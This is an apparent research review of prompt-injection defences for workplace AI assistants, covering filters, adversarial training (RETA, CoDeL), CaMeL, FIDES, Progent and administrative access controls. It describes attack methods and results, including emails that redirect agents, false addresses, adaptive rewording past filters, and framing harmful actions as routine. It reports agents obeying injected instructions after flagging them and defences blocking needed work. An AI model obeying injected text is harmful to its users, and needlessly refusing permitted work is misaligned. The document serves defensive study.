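|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 0.1% | 70 | 30 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Lenient | 0.01% | 50 | 50 | about 100 | 33% |

On the strict setting, the filter correctly classifies 99% of harmless documents and 90% of injections, yet fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real. If checking an alarm takes a minute, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all. If nobody checks them, employees lose about 10,000 legitimate documents a day and will soon ask for the filter to be removed. The lenient setting is manageable but misses half the attacks.

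Shire and Kim show the same effect with a real classifier. When one in ten texts was an injection, 89.3% of the classifier's alarms were real. When one in a thousand was an injection, only 7.0% of the same classifier's alarms were real. At the example's rate of one in ten thousand, the share would be below 1%.

Published false-alarm rates are often too high for the million documents a day in the example. *PromptShield* (2025) describes a popular detector that caught only 22.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3% of harmless inputs. At that rate, it would block 30,000 harmless documents a day. Even the Horizon-Labs classifier flagged 0.7% of harmless results in Liu's other agent benchmark, or about 7,000 a day. It raised no false alarms on 339 other results, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.9%. A tester would need tens of thousands of harmless examples to show that a filter raises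 only 100 false alarms in a million documents.

A company can reduce the number of alarms by screening only documents that outsiders wrote, but the filter will then miss injections in internal files. If outsiders wrote 5% of the documents, the strict setting blocks about 500 harmless ones a day.

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Under the instruction hierarchy, a method from 2024, developers train the model to give priority to messages from sources with more authority. The developer's instructions come before the user's, and the user's come before anything in a tool's output. If the user wants a summary and a retrieved email asks for a bank transfer, the model should write the summary. This training teaches the model to treat text according to its label in the context, so it depends on the model recognising which label a text belongs to.

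StruQ and SecAlign try to separate the request from the data. StruQ puts them into separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers, and trains the model to answer only the request. This is close to the two slots that Willison hoped for, except that the model still has to learn to respect the division. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to a prompt that contains an injection, teaching it to prefer the answer that does what the user asked over the one that obeys the injection.

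StruQ and SecAlign can both reduce how much useful work a model does. On the small model Llama 3 8B, each blocked every fixed attack in the *AttriGuard* comparison. But without an attack, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 35.3% to 17.7% with StruQ and 23.5% with SecAlign. Those percentages fit a set of only 34 tasks, which would mean a drop from 12 completed tasks to six with StruQ and eight with SecAlign.

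SecAlign's successor, MetaSecAlign, did not have this drawback. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it cut the success rate of one fixed attack from 22.1% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 59.8% to 78.3%. Task completion rose mainly because the extra training happened to correct many of the small formatting errors that Llama often made in its tool calls.

### How RETA trains a model

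Models trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to recognise only those attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces RETA, a method intended to avoid this. The researchers reason that an attacker can reword an injection indefinitely but can't change what the user asked for, so they train the model to compare its next action with the user's request instead of deciding whether a text looks suspicious.

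The model needs to be trained on varied attacks. In a trial run, the researchers used an automated attacker that earned a reward whenever it succeeded, and it ended up repeating a couple of approaches that worked. After a model was trained on these attacks, the success rate of one family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA's first stage therefore rewards the simulated attacker for variety as well as success:

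1. The attacker, which is itself an LLM, learns the basics from a few known attacks.
2. It writes an injection for a training task, and software places the text in the data that an undefended copy of the model will retrieve.
3. The copy carries out the task, and a program checks whether it also did what the injection asked.
4. Another LLM describes the strategy behind the injection and scores, from 1 to 5, how well a list of known strategies explains it. The reward for variety is (5 − score) ÷ 4, so a familiar strategy earns nothing and an entirely new one earns 1.
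5. Every successful injection goes into the training set. Every 50 steps, the researchers update the list with successful strategies that it had explained poorly, so repeating them stops paying.

In the second stage, the researchers first train the defending model on corrected examples. They take records of cases in which the undefended model completed both the user's task and the attacker's, and have that model rewrite each record to show it doing only the user's task and explaining why.

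The defending model then practises on whole tasks with injections from the first stage. Before each tool call, it has to identify anything in the latest retrieved text meant to redirect it, and explain how the call follows from the user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread mail, and one email contains an instruction to forward a contract. The user didn't ask the model to send anything, so it should finish the summary without forwarding the contract.

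For each attempt, the model gets one point if it didn't do the attacker's task, one if it completed the user's, and up to one for the quality of its explanations, as judged by another LLM. The explanations count for less than the results. Refusing every request is a poor strategy because it earns the point for resisting the attacker but not the one for completing the user's task.

### What RETA achieved

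He, Wang and colleagues tested RETA on two small open models with six kinds of adaptive attack. For each model, they used 40 AgentDojo cases in which the undefended version was vulnerable. The average attack success rate was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B. They also measured useful work on 97 tasks without attacks.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Tasks completed, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Tasks completed, Llama |
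|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 61.9% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| Spotlighting | 28.3% | 57.7% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Repeated request | 16.3% | 60.8% | 7.1% | 46.4% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 63.9% | 18.8% | 45.4% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 64.9% | 5.0% | 46.4% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 60.8% | 3.75% | 45.4% |

With RETA, Qwen completed only one fewer task out of 97, and Llama three fewer. Under attack, Qwen completed 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA and 57.5% without it. MetaSecAlign completed 69.2%, so a company that values finished work more than stopping the last few attacks might reasonably prefer it.

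Each average covers 240 results, from six attacks on 40 cases. RETA's rates come to seven successful attacks on Qwen and nine on Llama, compared with 30 and 12 for MetaSecAlign. RETA's advantage on Qwen is large, but the difference of three on Llama could be chance. Repeating the request also worked surprisingly well, halving attack success on both models without any training.

PIGuard's apparent ability to protect models without reducing task completion deserves some suspicion. In this test it didn't reduce attack success at all, and the Qwen model completed slightly more tasks with it than without. In the *AttriGuard* tests, which also used AgentDojo, PIGuard cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash completed from 57.6% to 34.8%. The two teams probably set it up differently.

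In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model correctly explained that an instruction was untrustworthy, then carried it out anyway. The training had rewarded explanations and final results, but never checked whether each action matched the explanation before it. In other cases, the model refused to use information that the user's task required. An assistant can't pay the bill in a file, for instance, if it treats everything in the file as suspect, because it has to get the amount from there.

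The reasoning before each tool call also makes the assistant slower and more expensive to run. Each test took place within a single session, so the tests don't cover text planted in an assistant's memory, as in the CoSnitch attack on Copilot.

### CoDeL

RETA's attacker trains against a fixed copy of the model. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, September 2026) instead trains the attacker and the model in alternating rounds. The automated attacker looks for injections that still work on the current model, the model trains on those, and the attacker then has to find others. It favours attacks in which the model works normally for several steps before it goes wrong.

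On Qwen2.5-7B, CoDeL cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2%. With no attack present, the model completed 77.9% of tasks, up from 63.2%. When the researchers trained the model on a fixed set of attacks instead, 9.7% of attacks succeeded, so the alternation seems to help. CoDeL also did fairly well on AutoDojo, the adaptive test by Ma and colleagues, where 8.1% of attacks succeeded.

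Yang and colleagues also tested RETA, and attacks succeeded against it 11.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen rate is about four times what RETA's developers reported and the Llama rate nearly three times, though the two teams used different attacks and different Qwen models. Each team found its own method best overall, which is common in this field. An independent test of both methods would be stronger evidence than either team's result.

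Both methods have so far worked on models far smaller than those in commercial assistants. OpenAI used a similar idea when it trained GPT-6 Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, but it has published less about how its version works.

### Why good static scores misled the field

For several years, developers published defences that let through almost no attacks in their own tests. They usually tested against fixed, public sets of attacks, often of the same kinds they had used to build the defence, as with PIGuard and BIPIA.

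A defence can also look good because the model already resists the attack. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even a useless defence would have scored close to perfect on that model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

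Their attackers had plenty of computing power and, in some cases, detailed knowledge of the defence. AutoDojo tested an attacker with only six rounds of revision and no knowledge of the defence, and its results weaken the argument that few criminals would go to the trouble of beating a filter. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the revised ones succeed. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of attacks against PIGuard rose from zero to 4.6%. Two other filters on GPT-4o-mini let through roughly two to three times as many revised attacks as fixed ones.

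### What these defences are worth

With PIGuard in place, 28.0% of attacks still succeeded, but the same kind of attack succeeded 52.4% of the time on the same agent with no defence, so the filter prevented almost half of the successes. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the injections Google found on the public web were crude, and a filter has a good chance of stopping those.

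A filter with many false alarms becomes harder to justify as models get better at resisting injections. PIGuard and one other filter each cut the number of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model Ma and colleagues tested. Such a filter may still be worth using with an assistant that follows half of all injections, but with one that follows 0.2%, it would prevent far fewer successful attacks while blocking just as many harmless documents.

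These defences also make attacks harder, but by less than one might expect from the percentages. To cancel RETA's reduction on Qwen, from 32.1% to 2.92%, an attacker would have to send about eleven times as many emails, which is still easy. Finding wording that works at all is harder, but anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and practise on it in private. Defenders can't easily prevent this, and the failed attempts never reach the victim's company.

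Filters have a more basic weakness when users leave decisions to a document. PIGuard let through 17.3% of Ma and colleagues' revised attacks when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever the document said. In the second case, the attacker's text can look like an ordinary part of the job. Defences that restrict the agent's actions worked much better on such requests because they don't have to recognise the attacker's text.

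## Can the software around the model limit what an injection achieves?

System-level defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. Ordinary software between the model and its tools enforces fixed rules about which actions and data flows are possible. If a rule prevents the assistant from sending the accounts outside the company, a more persuasive email makes no difference, because the software checks the action rather than the email's wording.

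Computer security has relied on this idea for decades. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares these defences to the reference monitor, a concept from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough for people to verify. A related rule of thumb for designers, from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, is that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a mistake or an injection.

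Software around the model can limit an injection with a very simple rule. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets in their context. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user saw it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. But this was an easy case, because software can search an answer for a known secret. An office assistant has to send documents to people, so its rules must distinguish the transfers the user wants from those the attacker wants.

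### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes work between them.

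If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the pattern works like this:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name, such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
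4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only write text. The privileged model, which could delete the mailbox, never receives the instruction. Willison allows one exception to the separation, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before it passes the answer to the privileged model.

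Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats whatever the user types as safe, so it fails if an attacker persuades the user to paste in malicious text.

Two years later, Willison learned of another weakness. The pattern protects the choice of tools better than the details of each tool call. He and his colleagues distinguish attacks that need an extra tool, such as making a payment when the user asked for a summary, from attacks that only change the details of an action the user wanted. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to an address in an email, the quarantined model has to find the address, and the attacker may have supplied it.

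### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues identified this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, and built a system called CaMeL to address it. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before any model reads untrusted text, then tracks where each value in the program came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request much like "send the report to the address in Anna's email".

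1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language, with steps to fetch the report, fetch Anna's email, extract an address from the email and send the report there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the report and the email. It attaches tags that record where each came from and who may read it.
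3. The quarantined model reads Anna's email and looks for the address. Its answer must have the form of an email address, so it can't return a paragraph of instructions.
4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email. The email is untrusted, so the address is too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool. In Willison's example, the policy lets the assistant send mail to a known, trusted address without asking, and the user can decide about any other.

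Suppose Anna's email contains an attacker's text, perhaps because she forwarded a message from outside the company. If the text tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox, the attack fails because the privileged model finished the program before any model read the email, and no step in the program forwards the mailbox. An instruction to delete files or post a link fails for the same reason.

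The attacker can still supply a false address. The quarantined model may return it instead of Anna's, and because it has the right format, the program continues with the wrong recipient. Only the policy can then keep the report from the attacker, for example by allowing the tool to send reports only to colleagues or to people who already have the right to read them. If the policy allows any recipient, the attacker gets the report even though the privileged model never saw the email.

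A good policy still can't determine whether an unfamiliar address is the attacker's or Anna's new one, because the tag records where the address came from, and that is the same email in either case. If CaMeL prompts the user to decide, the user needs to know Anna's address already or check it some other way.

Information can also leak without anyone sending it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one using errors triggered by the attacker. The tags record which values the program derived from which others, so they don't capture what an observer can infer from whether a step ran.

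### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL plans the whole job in advance, whereas FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, lets the model plan as it goes and puts two labels on everything the model reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that an integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the sources is untrusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read it.

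Microsoft gives an example in which nobody attacks the agent. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures yet, has also written to him. An agent that has read both emails might mention the figures in its reply to Marco. The people who may read that reply are those who could read both emails:

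{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't on the list, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking. If Priya had copied him into her email, he would be on the list and the agent could send it without asking.

Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people entitled to read it. The second rule would also stop the agent from sending the report to the false address in Anna's email, as long as the report's label listed the correct readers.

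Applied strictly, the rule about trust would make an email assistant nearly useless. After it read one email from a stranger, everything it did for the rest of the job would count as untrusted, so it couldn't do anything consequential. FIDES therefore borrows from Willison's pattern. When a tool returns text that would change the label on the model's context, the software shows the model a variable name in place of the text.

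Sometimes the main model's next step depends on the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent has a quarantined model check for a request and output only yes or no. The policy can let the main model see this output because it is too short to contain an instruction. If the output is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

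### A policy for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each of an agent's tool calls against a written policy, without changing the agent itself. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may be given, so a rule might allow Slack messages to only one account. The software blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so that it can continue with the rest of the job.

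An LLM writes the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so the LLM proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the LLM proposes limiting the Slack rule to that account. One of the recent messages then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, which may lead the LLM to propose a rule allowing that too.

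Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that can prove whether a new policy allows anything the old one didn't. A narrower policy takes effect at once, while a wider one needs approval. The rules for posting to Slack and forwarding the inbox therefore need approval, but the limit to one account doesn't. In tests on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, only 6% of the changes widened the policy.

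Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when the software approved every policy change automatically to imitate a careless user. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed unchanged, and zero when a person reviewed each policy. Progent also helped models that already resist injection, cutting the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

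Progent would protect less against the false address in Anna's email, because it checks the recipient but doesn't track where the agent found the address. The user's request doesn't include the address, so the policy has to either allow any recipient or take the address from the email. Progent is much easier to install, though, because a company can put it between an existing agent and its external tools, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. Installed this way, Progent doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

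### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, so it would cost more to run. The protection seems worth the drop of seven percentage points in tasks completed.

Other tests have found larger drawbacks. In tests by He and colleagues, no attacks on CaMeL succeeded either, but it completed about 20% less work and used about five times the tokens. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defences, but on four of their five models it also reduced completed work the most. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a November test on newly generated cases, in which attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time with CaMeL and 17.5% without any defence, but CaMeL completed only 27.5%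 of the tasks. An LLM-based filter let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. The percentages in this test fit a set of 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have let through one attack and the filter three. On those results, many companies would choose the filter, at least for an agent that can't cause large losses.

FIDES shows which kinds of work suffer. Costa and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, and compared it with an ordinary agent that had either no rules or the same kind of rules:

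| Kind of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules | Tasks whose steps depend on retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of tasks completed with no attack present. The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent, but the ordinary agent in that comparison has rules. Across the four areas, the agent without rules completed an average of 84% of tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES.

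The loss was smallest in the office tasks, which mostly involve mail, calendars and files, because few of them require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. Banking and Slack tasks often do, and FIDES lost about half of the work there. Travel did badly because GPT-4o was poor at working with hidden variables, even though the rules allowed most of the travel tools. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%, so some of this loss should shrink as models improve.

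Costa and colleagues found no successful injections against FIDES with the rules on, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without them. Hiding text prevented most of the attacks, but 21 still succeeded against FIDES when the rules were off. The labels were also unusually good because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, whereas no company has a list of where its attackers will write.

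### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Most of these results come from static tests, which made filters look much better than they were. Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers of system-level defences are repeating the mistake of relying on such tests. An adaptive attacker does face a harder problem against these defences, because rewording an email can get it past a filter but doesn't change who wrote it or which tools the policy allows.

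AutoDojo, the adaptive test by Ma and colleagues, gives some support to that argument. CaMeL and ROPE, a newer system from some of the same researchers, both track where data came from and resisted the attacks well. On GPT-4o-mini, 7.7% of the adapted attacks got past Progent, compared with 28.0% for the PIGuard filter. The exception was DRIFT, which uses an LLM at each stage to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. That check is in effect a filter, which an attacker can target. The attack success rate against DRIFT rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

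In Progent, the LLM that writes the policy can also be fooled. Narisetty and colleagues handwrote an attack on it that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. They ran every test three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Result | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
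| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut mean attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. This is encouraging, but the test was small, covering one weak model, eight user tasks in each of three areas and one adaptive attack. The office tasks don't help to measure Progent's effect, because no injections succeeded there even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, mean attack success would be about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

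The 2.6% may also reflect a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that phrasing the instruction as routine made it work better on the policy writer but left the agent less likely to act on it. They didn't try an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, which is the obvious way round a fixed rule. All four researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this approach, though they state the limits of their test openly.

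The protection had drawbacks here too. With it, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Shi and colleagues had found that Progent hardly affected useful work, but they used a much stronger model, GPT-4o.

*INFUSE* (October 2026) reports less favourable results from adapting Progent and CaMeL's approach to agents that work by typing shell commands. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success on any of the five models tested. The adapted Progent also cut completed work by 64–75% on three of the four models where the researchers measured it. They limit their conclusion to these adaptations and don't extend it to the original systems. Still, it makes sense that a shell would be difficult, because it is a single tool that can do almost anything. A rule that allows "send an email to Anna" is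 precise, but a rule for a shell has to account for what each command does.

*Flowsh* (2026) instead lets a shell command run and checks labels when the command tries to change a file or use the network. It completed 88.2% of office-style knowledge tasks, but only 58.8% when it blocked every violation and had no way to approve exceptions. A third of the tasks it completed therefore depended on exceptions.

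### Who writes the rules?

All of these systems depend on someone writing the right policy, which is a lot of work. Willison says that asking users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", and that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully understood the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. CaMeL's developers list the burden of writing and maintaining policies among its limitations.

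The work also grows with each tool. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's prototype, a developer must describe the format of every tool's results, write code that passes on the labels, and write or choose a policy. More detailed policies can express more, but *SPA* (2026) points out that security then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete, whereas a simpler system has one general rule for everything.

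Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats data from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads the inbox, the system will trust email from anyone. The mistake can be hard to notice because the agent will work normally, and probably better than with the label. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should reverse this default, which would be safer but would block more work.

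Developers also have to know every way data can leave. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved websites as public channels, which would cover the image requests in EchoLeak. A policy would have been less likely to cover ReLeak's second route, in which Copilot saved a file and Microsoft's own servers later sent the data out while processing it. Saving a file to the user's own storage looks like a private action.

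The usual solution is to have software write the policies. Progent shows that an LLM can do this fairly well, and that a solver can stop it from quietly giving the agent more access. But the solver can only compare one policy with another. If the first policy is too broad, every later one can be narrower and still allow the attack. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that malicious tool results can cause the update mechanism to loosen Progent's restrictions. Requiring approval for broader policies addresses this if the approver reviews them attentively.

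Another reply is to use the notes that many tools already come with on whether they only read data or can also destroy it. Microsoft suggests basing simple rules on these notes, such as having a person review every destructive action. This takes much less work than writing a policy for each tool, but it is also much less precise.

### When the email contains the task

Employees often want an assistant to do what an email asks, such as paying an invoice, or replying to a customer and fixing whatever is wrong. *Trident* (2026) explains that an attacker can control an agent that reads the raw email, but the agent can't do the task without reading it. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES was working as intended in many of the banking tasks it failed. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules blocked the payment because an outsider could have written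 the file.

The software around the model may be unable to stop an injection when the user's request is very open-ended. He and colleagues exclude requests such as "complete the to-do list in this file" from what their defence is meant to cover. If outsiders can edit the file, an attacker can add an item to the list without needing to trick the model, because the user has already told it to do whatever the list says.

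FIDES's yes-or-no questions help when the agent needs only a little information from the email. But *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that even one yes or no can be enough to make an agent take the wrong course of action. If the question is whether a manager has approved an invoice, the attacker only needs to make the answer "yes".

Seip and colleagues propose checking the value itself. Software first works out what the value should be from trusted sources, without looking at the email, and then checks that the actual value matches. For Anna's address, a trusted source could be the company's list of contacts. The attacker can make the check fail but can't get his own address accepted. In one set of tests with agents that operate a computer through its screen, this approach completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for a version of CaMeL,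 and no attack succeeded. The approach works only when a trusted source has the answer. The company's contacts won't include a new supplier's bank details, and a false account number would do the most harm in that case.

Newer systems also try to avoid blocked actions or recover from them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Prudentia, which takes the rules into account while planning so that it runs into fewer of them. *APPA* (2026) gives the agent approved ways to recover from a block. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and its developers saw no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The corresponding author works for a vendor, Archestra, and the result holds only for the policies tested, but it suggests that agents lose some work because they stop too early.

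### Harm without a forbidden action

An injection can do harm without breaking any of these rules. In the two-model pattern, an email can make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the controller will display it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the summary empty. A stricter policy could prevent the agent from sending anything based on untrusted text, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of outside emails.

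Shi and colleagues exclude two such cases from what Progent is meant to stop: attacks that change only what the agent writes, and attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. For example, if a user asks an agent to choose and order a product, text on a seller's web page may lead it to choose that seller's product. Placing an order is what the user asked for, so no rule about tool calls will block it.

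Reports of zero successful attacks partly depend on leaving such cases out. With the rules on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES and 14 against a simpler version. Costa and colleagues inspected these and decided that none was a real injection. In some, the rules had blocked the action or allowed it by design. In others, the attack had changed the text of an answer without changing what the agent did or leaking anything confidential.

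That is a fair way to test rules about actions, but an employee may still act on the altered text. If an assistant's summary of a supplier's email contains a false account number, an employee with permission to make payments may send money to that account without opening the email, so the attack can succeed even if the assistant can't make payments.

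## What can an organisation change in its own settings and access rights?

An employer that buys a finished assistant can decide which files the assistant can find, whose text it reads, which tools it has, where it can send data and how fast somebody can switch it off. The employer can't retrain the model or rebuild the assistant along the lines of CaMeL.

Official advice on these settings rests mostly on established security principles. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommended roughly a hundred practices in May 2026 but gave no measured effect for any of them. The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August and, according to the news site DIGIT, expects effective practices to change as the evidence develops. The lack of trials hardly matters for some measures, because an assistant without access to the payroll folder can't leak its contents. Trials would be more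 useful for measuring how often companies set such limits correctly and how much useful work the limits prevent.

### What the assistant can read

The first step is to review shared files before anyone switches the assistant on. In Microsoft's products, most of these files are in SharePoint, which divides them into "sites" for teams or projects. According to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, every company with at least one Copilot licence already has a tool that flags sites open to almost everyone, folders that no longer follow their site's permissions, and sites without an owner. Somebody then has to decide who needs access to each site or folder, which takes time.

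In the meantime, an administrator can hide a risky site from Copilot by turning on a site setting that is off by default. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains that this doesn't change permissions, so employees can still open the files, but Copilot's searches no longer find them. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to take effect.

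Hiding a site can stop an injected instruction from finding a forgotten salary spreadsheet through a trainee's assistant. It gives much less protection when the target uses that spreadsheet, because Copilot can still find files that the user owns or has recently worked on. The payroll manager's assistant can therefore still reach the payroll, and an attacker would most want to email the payroll manager. The setting also doesn't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, or a document the user already has open. A Microsoft notice to administrators describes a stricter version that keeps everything on a hidden site out of Copilot and search, which should close the gap for recently used files.

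For the most sensitive sites, Microsoft has a stronger control that restricts access to a fixed list of people, regardless of any wider permissions. Everyone else and their assistants lose access to the files. This is a better long-term answer than hiding sites. Microsoft treats hiding as a temporary measure and warns that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete.

The company can check the result by searching as people in different roles. Microsoft suggests confirming that finance staff can't find HR data and that sales staff can still find their clients' details. The second check is easy to forget, but employees who can't find what they need will ask for the old permissions back.

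Companies can also label documents and emails as confidential and set a rule that bars Copilot from using them. This protection failed in early 2026, when an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot Chat use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. Copilot was drawing on people's own mail folders, which limited the harm, but until the fix arrived an injection could have used messages that companies believed were blocked.

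A label is therefore worth adding and testing as a second barrier behind permissions. Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about a fictitious project and asked Copilot about it. The fix was already in place, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. An administrator could repeat this test in every important folder, and again after major updates.

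### Whose text it reads

David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. No company would let an outsider use its payroll system, so an assistant shouldn't be able to use that system while it is reading an outsider's email.

One way to apply this is to use two assistants, one that reads outside mail but can't open confidential files, and one that reads confidential files but no outside mail. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on anything that passes between them. Like Meta's Rule of Two, this is a security principle rather than a tested remedy, but the reasoning is sound because the attacker's text and the confidential data never enter the same context.

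If an organisation splits work between two assistants, injected instructions will still reach the second if it receives free text from the first, so it is safer to pass on only a date, a number or a choice from a fixed list. A general assistant such as Copilot is hard to divide because it reads an employee's mail and files under a single sign-in. The separation works best for assistants that a company sets up for one job.

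An assistant's memory can also undo the separation if it keeps planted text between sessions, as Copilot's did in CoSnitch. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends keeping memory separate for each user and session, and setting an expiry date for it. If the product doesn't offer that, the company can turn memory off, though employees will then have to repeat their preferences.

### Tools and credentials

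A cautious default is to give the assistant read-only access to other systems and add permission to make changes only when a particular task needs it. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also advises companies to restrict who can turn on connectors, which link an assistant to other systems, and to keep an inventory of them. Google Workspace administrators can similarly control which outside apps have access to company data. A central inventory lets the organisation notice the risky combinations of tools that worry Willison, which nobody sees if each employee adds their own.

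The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends approving particular versions of each tool. Otherwise, a supplier's update could give a calendar tool the ability to send invitations after the company had approved it as read-only.

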